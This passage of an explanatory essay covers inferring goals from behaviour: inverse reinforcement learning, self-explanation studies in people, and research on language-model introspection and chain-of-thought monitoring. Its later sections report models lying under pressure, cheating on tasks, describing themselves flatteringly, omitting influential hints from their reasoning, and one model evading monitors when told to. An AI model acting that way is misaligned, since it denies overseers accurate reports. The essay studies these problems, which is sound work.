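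Doubling every reward also leaves the better road better. So does adding 5 to the reward for every step, as long as that includes the steps she spends at her desk.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, call it the state's potential, and define a new reward

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose Ana's map has three states: home, the park on the long road, and the office, where she stays and receives no further reward. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 1 for home, 10 for the park and 0 for the office.

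| | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 2 | 2 + 9 − 1 = 10 |
| Park to office | 5 | 5 + 0 − 10 = −5 |
| Home to office | 6 | 6 + 0 − 1 = 5 |
| Total by the long road | 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 | 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = 5.5 |
| Total by the short road | 6 | 5 |

The long road scores half a point more in both columns. Entering the park adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ at once, and leaving it subtracts 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9 at Ana's starting point, so the two cancel. Only the potential of home remains, and she loses that on either road. The same cancellation happens on any map, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal as long as the discount factor stays the same.

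Yet Ana's feelings differ between the two columns. With $R$, she mildly enjoys the park and looks forward to getting to work. With $R'$, she loves reaching the park and hates leaving it for the office.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguities that matter from those that don't. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states are equivalent, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first into the second. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity between equivalent rewards representational unidentifiability and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. They also include the constant reward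 in this category, since any behaviour is optimal for an agent that has one.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environment that the observer happened to watch. Further environments can remove it. Amin and Singh start from a result by Ng and Russell, which is that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

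$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state, $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under the action, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The condition means that Ana never gains by leaving her policy for one step and then returning to it. It consists of linear inequalities, so it confines $R$ to a region with flat sides. Setting every reward to zero always satisfies them, which is why the constant reward is never ruled out. Each new environment adds inequalities and may shrink the region.

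The observer may not need many environments. Suppose Ana likes being at the office most and being at home least. The observer can set those rewards at 1 and 0, and wants to find the reward $x$ for being in the park. He offers her a choice between a day in the park and a lottery that sends her to the office with probability 1/2 and otherwise home. If she takes the park, $x$ is at least 1/2, and the next lottery can raise the probability of the office to 3/4. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices determine $x$ to within a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set up any environment needs only a logarithmic number of them. They also show that an observer who must choose from a fixed list can do close to the best possible by always picking the environment that seems likely to reveal the most.

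A psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze has some of this power, but the neighbour has very little. The result also requires Ana to choose optimally in every environment, so she must know the odds in each lottery. The same difficulty arose with the two job applications, where the assistant could not assume it knew what she believed.

Amin and Singh also assume that rewards depend only on the state. Without this assumption, $R$ and $R'$ would remain indistinguishable however many roads the observer moved, because shaping leaves Ana's best choices unchanged on every map if the discount factor stays the same. A shaping term depends on where Ana came from as well as where she went, so a reward that depends only on the state can't contain one unless the term is constant. The assumption is a reasonable simplification for many purposes, but the observer can't learn from Ana's walks that her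 enjoyment of the office doesn't depend on how she got there.

Cao and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the state and the action. They study an agent like the one in the random-slips model. If $\lambda$ sets the amount of randomness and $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, every reward function that fits the policy has the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s').$$

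The function $v$ gives the value the agent expects from each state onwards, and the policy doesn't restrict it. For any $v$, exactly one reward function produces both that $v$ and the observed policy. For example, with three states and two actions in each, the reward function has six unknown numbers. The policy supplies only three numbers, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to one, and the values of $v$ are the other three. In Ana's case, the observer can't separate what she enjoys now from what she is looking forward to.

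Cao and colleagues show that an observer can work out the reward function, up to an added constant, by also watching a second agent with the same reward function. The second agent must have a different discount factor or live in an environment where actions have sufficiently different effects. Suppose Ana has an impatient colleague with a discount factor of 0.5. If they share the reward $R$, the long road is worth $2 + 0.5 \times 5 = 4.5$ to the colleague and the short road 6, so she takes the short road. If they share $R'$, the long road is worth $10 - 2.5 = 7.5$ and the short road 5, so she takes the long one. The observer can therefore use the colleague's choice to distinguish $R$ from $R'$, which is impossible from Ana's walks alone.

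Some pairs of environments don't differ enough to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can make the rewards identical. Even environments that pass this test may be so similar that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. The observer must also know both discount factors and the amount of randomness, and be right that the two agents want the same things. If the colleague takes the short road because she dislikes parks, the calculation will produce a precise reward that describes neither agent's goals.

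### When the assumed link is slightly wrong

Every method so far relies on a behavioural model, an assumption about how goals lead to choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred goals become unreliable. They analyse the three most common models. One assumes the agent always chooses optimally, and the other two assume different kinds of noisy choice.

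If a noisy model of the agent's choices is exactly right, and the observer uses the inferred reward only in the environment where they learned it, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. All the reward functions that fit the agent's choices will rank all policies in the same order. Under the model of perfect choice, the observer can identify the best policies but generally not the order of the rest.

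The noisy models also tolerate some mistakes by the observer, while the model of perfect choice tolerates none. An observer who misjudges how noisy Ana's choices are will still rank her options correctly. With the standard model of random slips, an observer who wants only the best policy can be wrong about much more, as long as Ana takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

Skalse and Abate find no useful guarantee for even the smallest errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. With a slightly wrong discount factor, none of the three models can guarantee a bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Applying a correctly inferred reward in a slightly different environment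 gives no useful guarantee either.

Ana's map shows how a tiny change can matter so much. If we start again from $R$ but give the park a potential of −100 and home a potential of 0, entering the park scores −88 and going on from there to the office scores 105. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long road is worth $-88 + 94.5 = 6.5$, as before. With 0.89, it is worth $-88 + 93.45 = 5.45$, less than the 6 for the short road, although the long road is still better under the original $R$. A more negative potential for the park would produce the same reversal with a smaller change in the discount factor.

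These are worst cases, and most people would immediately reject a reward of −88 for entering a park. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors but that better models reduce them. So the theorems show that an observer who wants a guarantee has to exclude the strange reward functions on some other grounds, not that inverse reinforcement learning usually fails. Real people also depart systematically from all three models. For instance, they tend to discount the future more steeply at first and less steeply later, which no single discount factor can describe.

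### Why any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer tries to infer the behavioural model along with the goal, instead of assuming it. In their setup, the observer knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

Knowing Ana's policy is enough to tell the four Anas apart wherever they would act differently, but the policy alone doesn't determine her goal. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Suppose Ana acts like the one with the false belief. The natural explanation is that she wanted to get to work quickly all along, but her behaviour is also compatible with wanting to be late or wanting to collect parking tickets.

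One might dismiss that planner as a trick. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore look more closely at some of the pairs that fit. They define the negative of a planner as the one that treats each reward as the original planner would treat its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. They also define $R_\pi$, which gives 1 point for whatever the agent actually does in each state and 0 for anything else. The greedy planner $p_g$ always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Here is how these pairs explain Ana's walk:

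| Pair | What Ana wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| $(p, R)$, the natural account | To get to work quickly | Sensibly, apart from a false belief |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what she does at each step | Perfectly |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | To avoid exactly what she does at each step | As badly as possible |
| $(-p, -R)$ | To get to work slowly | As the natural Ana would if she wanted to be quick |

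Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. The sign-flipped pair at the bottom works because two reversals cancel: $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. All five accounts predict that Ana will switch when she hears that the short road is open. On the natural account she has corrected a mistake, while on the sign-flipped account the news has made her worse at getting what she wants.

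An assistant that cares about Ana's goals should tell the natural Ana about the road at once and keep the news from the sign-flipped Ana. For the Ana who wants nothing, it doesn't matter whether the assistant tells her.

To measure how badly an assistant could go wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the gap between the best result available under the true reward and the result that the assistant's policy gets. They adapt a theorem by Everitt and colleagues from 2017. Whatever policy $\pi$ the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the greatest regret possible:

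$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Suppose the assistant chooses Ana's road, and the right road is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Its regret is how much value it loses by not choosing the right road. If it always chooses the short road, its regret could be 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its regret is 1 on average, whichever road is right. Since behaviour alone excludes no reward function, studying Ana's behaviour can't guarantee a lower average regret than the coin does.

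### Why simple explanations don't help

Readers of the table will probably say that the natural account is the simplest. When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. In a common version of the razor, each extra bit in that program halves the probability of the explanation.

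Their argument begins by showing that no pair of planner and reward function that fits Ana can be much simpler than her policy. This is because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and doing so takes very little extra code. The degenerate pairs are close to this lower limit, because a program that already produces her policy needs only a short addition to turn that policy into $(p_\pi, 0)$ or $(p_g, R_\pi)$.

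The natural account is at best about as simple as a degenerate pair, even if it is the best summary of Ana's behaviour. "She wants to get to work quickly and thinks the road is closed" is much shorter than a list of everything she would do in every situation, but the program for a degenerate pair can use the same compression. It can compute Ana's actions from the natural account and then relabel them as exactly what she wanted at each step.

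Armstrong and Mindermann think that favouring simpler accounts makes the natural account of a person's goals less probable than a degenerate one. A full account of a person's goals and errors has to specify every error and its size. Experiments have found, for example, that after people think of the last digits of their social security number, those digits affect how much they will pay for goods. A full account has to include how strong this bias is for each person and each kind of good, such as wine or chocolate. Much of that information is about how to divide behaviour into goals and mistakes, which can't be determined from the policy. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the division takes 10,000 bits and the relabelling that produces the degenerate account takes 100, the natural account starts out $2^{9900}$ times less probable than the degenerate one.

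Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the natural account is more complex than the alternatives. Part of their support is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to read goals off behaviour and not found one. The conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if it is false, simplicity doesn't single out the natural account. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both signs adds almost nothing to a program's length.

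They consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward separately. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but would allow mixtures that treat Ana as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

The most serious technical objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For any two programming languages, an object's complexity differs by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the natural account of Ana has the one-character code "0" and all its rivals are extremely long, so that Occam's razor gives the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which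 operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum have short programs. They also accept that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

The objection therefore shows a gap in the theorem but doesn't help observers much. The designer of the language would need to know which account of Ana was right, or at least what a correct account looks like, before choosing the codes, and could not have learned this from her behaviour.

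### How people manage to read one another

If the argument is right, it applies to people as well as machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people can do this because they share normative assumptions about goals and mistakes. Nobody could have derived these assumptions from behaviour alone, because doing so would require assumptions of the same kind. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts alone do not imply what ought to be.

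Their evidence for shared assumptions is that people's judgements often agree, and the café experiments described earlier point the same way. The success of everyday mind-reading shows that people share assumptions that work well for living together, but it can't independently show that those assumptions are true. If the neighbour correctly predicts that Ana will switch roads, that doesn't support the natural account over the others, because they all make the same prediction. If he tells her about the road and she thanks him, her thanks are part of her policy too, and the sign-flipped account can treat them as another action that goes against her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann more or less build the shared assumptions into what they mean by a "reasonable" account, which is one that fits human judgements about rationality.

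The mathematics doesn't settle whether Ana's case is one of underdetermination or indeterminacy. Either way, an observer needs more than the policy to identify the agent's goals.

Looking inside an agent might reveal a goal that its choices leave unclear. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house with three kings. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but her opponent Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to win his heart by losing to him and be taking his confidence to mean that he has the better hand. Her decision fits both goals, even though they are opposites. But if Alice followed a program, the version that wanted money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in when it was above half. The version that wanted to lose would estimate it from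 Bob's manner and stay in when it was below half. Reading the program could then settle which goal she had, provided that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented that. Chalmers's work on interpreting a system's internal states deals with the same difficulty.

### Can a machine have the same assumptions?

A designer can give a machine assumptions that it could not have learned by watching. The designer might start by telling it that severe pain is bad for Ana. This rules out the account in which she wants nothing, and the reverse of any account in which she dislikes pain. It doesn't rule out a planner that ignores her goals, because that planner fits every reward function, including those in which pain is bad.

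The designer could add the assumption that Ana generally gets more of what she wants than someone acting at random would. This rules out accounts in which she systematically acts against her own goals, but accounts that treat her mistakes as things she wanted still fit the assumption very well. To exclude those, the designer has to identify some mistakes, for example by specifying that a walk she took because of a false belief about a closed road isn't evidence that she likes the walk. Even a machine that stays uncertain between several accounts needs a starting probability for each, and her behaviour can't determine all of those probabilities.

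Researchers have tried several ways of modeling the errors people make in pursuing their goals. Evans and colleagues wrote particular kinds of error into their model by hand. A machine can instead learn a planner, either by starting from noisy rationality and adjusting it or by studying tasks where the goals are already known. Armstrong and Mindermann saw promise in an early attempt. But according to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues reported significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried to learn people's biases and goals in separate steps. Learning from tasks with known goals also assumes that people make similar errors in other tasks.

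Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a designer can't avoid judgements of this kind by appealing to biology. On the proposal they reject, apparent mistakes may have been efficient shortcuts in the environments where humans evolved, and a machine could work out human goals from what the shortcuts were for. This assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly not the case. For example, someone who uses contraception acts against the evolutionary goal of reproduction without being mistaken about what she wants.

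People also share only some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite two studies as evidence that judgements about rationality depend on more than behaviour. In one, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In the other, participants disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer can probably rely on nearly everyone to agree that burning one's hand is a mistake, but can't expect the same agreement about whether Ana is making a mistake when she gives up a promotion to live near her mother. In judging her choice, the machine would be using its designer's view, or the average view of whoever supplied the training examples.

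The problem becomes harder when the machine also influences the person it is observing. If an advertisement manipulates Ana into buying an expensive bicycle, a machine that takes purchases at face value will conclude that she wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two possible explanations in terms of planners and rewards. Ana's goals may include owning the bicycle once she has seen the advertisement, in which case she pursued them rationally, or her goals may have stayed the same while the advertisement led her to act against them. They call the second case overriding her reward function, and define it by the high regret her behaviour then produces. The definition is rough, since under it a machine that leaves her ordinary mistakes alone is also overriding her. It also requires already knowing her reward function, so it can't be used to find it. A machine that gives even a small probability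 to the first explanation, on which she welcomes the change, may calculate that it should bring the change about if the new goal is much easier to satisfy than the old one.

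## Can an agent tell us what its goals are?

The neighbour could simply ask Ana why she takes the long road. Her answer is part of her policy, so it helps only if he assumes that people are mostly honest and mostly right about themselves. Psychologists have tested whether people are right about themselves, and AI researchers have recently asked the same question about language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text.

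### When people explain their own choices

In a well-known study, researchers asked passers-by to choose the best of several pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people heavily favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they gave other reasons, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered.

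The study comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which also reviews many experiments by other psychologists. In one, people afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound was fake, and it stayed calm. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sound was just noise, yet they did not report being less afraid. In another, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who thought they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the essay's view. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and believed it was the old one.

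Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own responses usually don't observe what caused them, and instead rely on a general theory of what causes such responses. Someone who says she bought an umbrella because it was raining is probably right, but a stranger could have given the same explanation. On this view, self-explanations are accurate when the real cause is obvious and plausible, but not when it is something unexpected, such as the effect of a stocking's position on which one a shopper chooses.

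Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice, but three times used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

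Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even when it included people who mentioned a swap in an interview afterwards. Participants noticed slightly more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Their explanations for swapped photographs were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswapped ones. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Others praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they were apparently still describing the face they had chosen.

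The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas after people had picked a favourite, and tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made. But little was at stake in any of these choices, so the results don't show that people would miss a swap in an important one, such as which flat to rent.

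### What people know without watching themselves

Minsky thought that the self-aware parts of a mind are only a small portion of it, and that they steer the rest without knowing how it works. He invited readers to watch themselves turn a corner. A walker first tips towards the inside of the turn and begins to fall, then catches herself on the next step. Most people have done this for decades without knowing it. Minsky suspected that we learn about our own minds much as we learn about other people's, by inference from evidence.

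His walker knows that she is turning and that she is heading for the door, even though she doesn't know how she turns. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this practical knowledge and made it central to her book *Intention* (1957). In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney illustrate it with a man sketching a robot. If someone asks why he is moving his pencil, he can answer that he is drawing a robot, and if they ask why again, that he wants to express his enthusiasm for the subject. He doesn't have to watch his hand to know this. According to Anscombe, people act intentionally only when they have this kind of knowledge of what they are doing.

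Anscombe also imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what the man buys, the detective has recorded it wrongly, but if the shopper's own list doesn't match, he has bought the wrong thing. So stating an intention is different from guessing as an outside observer would. If Ana says that she will take the short road tomorrow, she is partly deciding whether she will, and she can make her statement true by acting on it.

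This is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's results. The people at the stocking display knew they were choosing the pair they liked best, but not what had caused that pair to look best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. That seems a fair reply for the stockings, but it works less well for the faces, because "she had dark hair" is exactly the kind of reason that would answer Anscombe's question "Why?", and it was false. Still, participants gave these reasons after the photographs had been swapped, so they may have known what they were doing as they chose and been wrong about it only afterwards.

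Practical knowledge also has a limited range. The man with the pencil might secretly hope that robots will one day rule the world and treat him kindly because of his drawing. On Zhang and Varshney's reading of Anscombe, that hope goes beyond the intention with which he draws. A principal often wants to know about motives like this, and about what the agent would do in circumstances that haven't come up.

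### Goals that are not yet settled

Sometimes a person gives a poor report because there is no definite goal to report. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

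Many people chose a safe bet over a long shot, but put a higher price on the long shot when they had to say what each was worth to them. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds.

Suppose Ana picks the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for as little as $4 and the long shot for no less than $5. Then she prefers the long shot to $4.50, $4.50 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. These preferences are circular, so no reward function can represent them, even though she has reported each one accurately, as far as anyone can tell.

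An observer can try to tell a misreported goal from an unsettled one by asking for the same information in several ways. If Ana's choices agree with each other and only her explanation conflicts with them, she probably has a stable goal that she describes badly. If her choices change with the form of the question, she may not have a settled preference between the bets. The test isn't conclusive, because one method of asking could be distorting a real preference, and a single bias could make all her answers agree. An assistant acting for Ana can look for better evidence if she has misreported her goal. But if her goal is unsettled, the assistant's choice of question may decide the answer, so it would do better to show her the conflict and let her decide.

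Minsky's remark that our goals are ambiguous fits the unsettled cases well, but it goes too far as a claim about all goals. Most people know they want to keep both hands, for example, without being asked a carefully worded question.

### Can a model describe its own tendencies?

Language models learn from text in which people constantly explain themselves, so a model's fluent explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence that it knows anything about itself. Jan Betley and colleagues looked for better evidence in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They gave models extra training on examples of a tendency, such as choosing gambles over guaranteed rewards, but never trained them to describe it. The models could often describe the tendency when asked.

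Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on openly available models. They asked the risk-taking model questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and classified all its answers as self-aware. The share was 82 to 85 per cent for a model trained to write insecure code, depending on how they had trained it, and 56 to 72 per cent for models trained to manoeuvre a player into saying a secret word.

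They also produced nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The pattern may simply make the model more likely both to choose risky gambles and to answer "risk", without the model using any record of its choices. Its self-description would still be correct and useful to an observer. But one strong, newly trained tendency is easier to describe than the mixture of tendencies a model normally has.

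Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied that mixture in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how twelve models behaved in nine sets of tests, including tests of discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They then asked each model to predict how its behaviour would vary from one situation to another. A correlation of 1 between prediction and behaviour would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean the prediction was no help.

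| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's view of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' views of themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

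One set of tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. Given only a description, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject. An observer could have ranked the subjects more accurately from other models' behavior than from Llama's own prediction.

The models' answers about themselves were also flattering. In tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models gave figures about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest recent models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the margin of error allows for a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also couldn't tell whether some models had behaved well because they recognised the tests.

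These results seem to conflict with an earlier study by Felix Binder and colleagues, *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and each model did this better than a different model trained on the same data to predict those answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that both results could hold because a network about to answer a question may already be computing the property it has to predict, but doesn't compute how often it would behave a certain way across hundreds of situations. If they are right, models are worst at describing dispositions that show across varied circumstances, and goals are dispositions of this kind. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

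### Noticing a planted thought

An observer who knows what is happening inside a model can check its self-reports directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by inserting a known concept into a model's activations. He recorded the activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference back while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. He counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then named the right concept. This was meant to exclude cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

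Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best settings. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, and the injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey stresses that failure is still the norm, and that the model may invent details such as how the thought "felt".

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, the model said it had intended the word. Its answer therefore depended on its internal state, as a self-report should, but was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

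*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. The Qwen model reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of coherent trials, depending on where in the network it was made, but never correctly named the concept in more than 14 per cent. Three-quarters of its wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people notice that they have responded in some way and fill in a plausible reason.

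Even reports of bare detection need careful interpretation. At many settings, Qwen answered "yes" as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether a different model had received a thought as when they asked about Qwen itself. At one of the more reliable settings, it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so there does seem to be a real effect beyond the false claims.

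Training strongly affects these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that after only its initial training on text, a model was about as likely to report an injected thought when there was none as when there was one. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers taught models to tell the difference, but it also seems to have taught them to deny having thoughts at all. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, one model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model that reports noticing nothing may therefore be repeating a denial it learned in training.

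A planted concept such as "bread" is not a goal, so a model's ability to detect the concept does not show that it can report its goals.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more promising than an explanation given afterwards. In the debate that followed Nisbett and Wilson's paper, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people give good evidence about their thinking if they think aloud while working on a problem. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, and the model also uses the text to reach its answer.

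In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested how much such reasoning leaves out. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

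Researchers disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes similar tests, with hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might look harder for arguments in favour of the professor's answer, find some, and choose that answer because of them. Its reasoning would then be incomplete but not false. Researchers can separately test whether the written steps affect the answer, for example by cutting them short or inserting a mistake.

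For an observer who wants to know a motive, however, the missing professor is the important part. In its review of this research, *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how much an observer can learn from the reasoning about what influenced the behaviour. A model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control the content of its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and notes that these findings come largely from tests in which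 people instructed the model to evade its monitors.

OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flagging relied on the written reasoning, the drop could reflect better behaviour, less revealing reasoning, or both. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

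Some of its researchers had already called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" check in a 2025 paper they co-wrote, Gizmodo reported. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes signals through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. They worried mainly that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

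### How much a denial is worth

An agent's statement is evidence to the extent that it is more likely if true than if false. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10 per cent of models of some kind would misuse a tool. When asked, 95 per cent of those deny it, and so do 99 per cent of the models that wouldn't. After a denial, the probability that a model would misuse the tool falls only from 10 per cent to

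$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 9.6\%.$$

An admission raises the probability to about 36 per cent. This is far from proof, since models also make false claims about themselves, such as having hands, but it is a good reason to investigate.

Written reasoning works similarly. A plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought is strong evidence about its goals. The absence of such a plan is reassuring only if a cheating model would probably have written one down, and the better a model controls what it writes, the less safe this is to assume. To estimate how often cheating models write down their plans, researchers need to study models whose goals they already know, such as those they have deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective.

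## What goes wrong when an optimiser is given an incomplete statement of what people want?

A complete statement of Ana's goals would have to cover situations she has never faced, so neither her choices nor what she says about her goals can provide one. Most people who do things for her manage without a complete statement. An optimiser may not, because its search gives no weight to anything the statement leaves out.

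Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the machine has finished. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner, who sees the unsaleable stock six months after he should have stopped production. Speed matters to the argument because an owner who checked the warehouse every evening could live with the same badly chosen goal.

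Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine might win by those rules while sacrificing everything else, including the country's survival. He took the possibility seriously because draughts programs, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could already beat the people who had written them. He thought people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps long after it had done its work.

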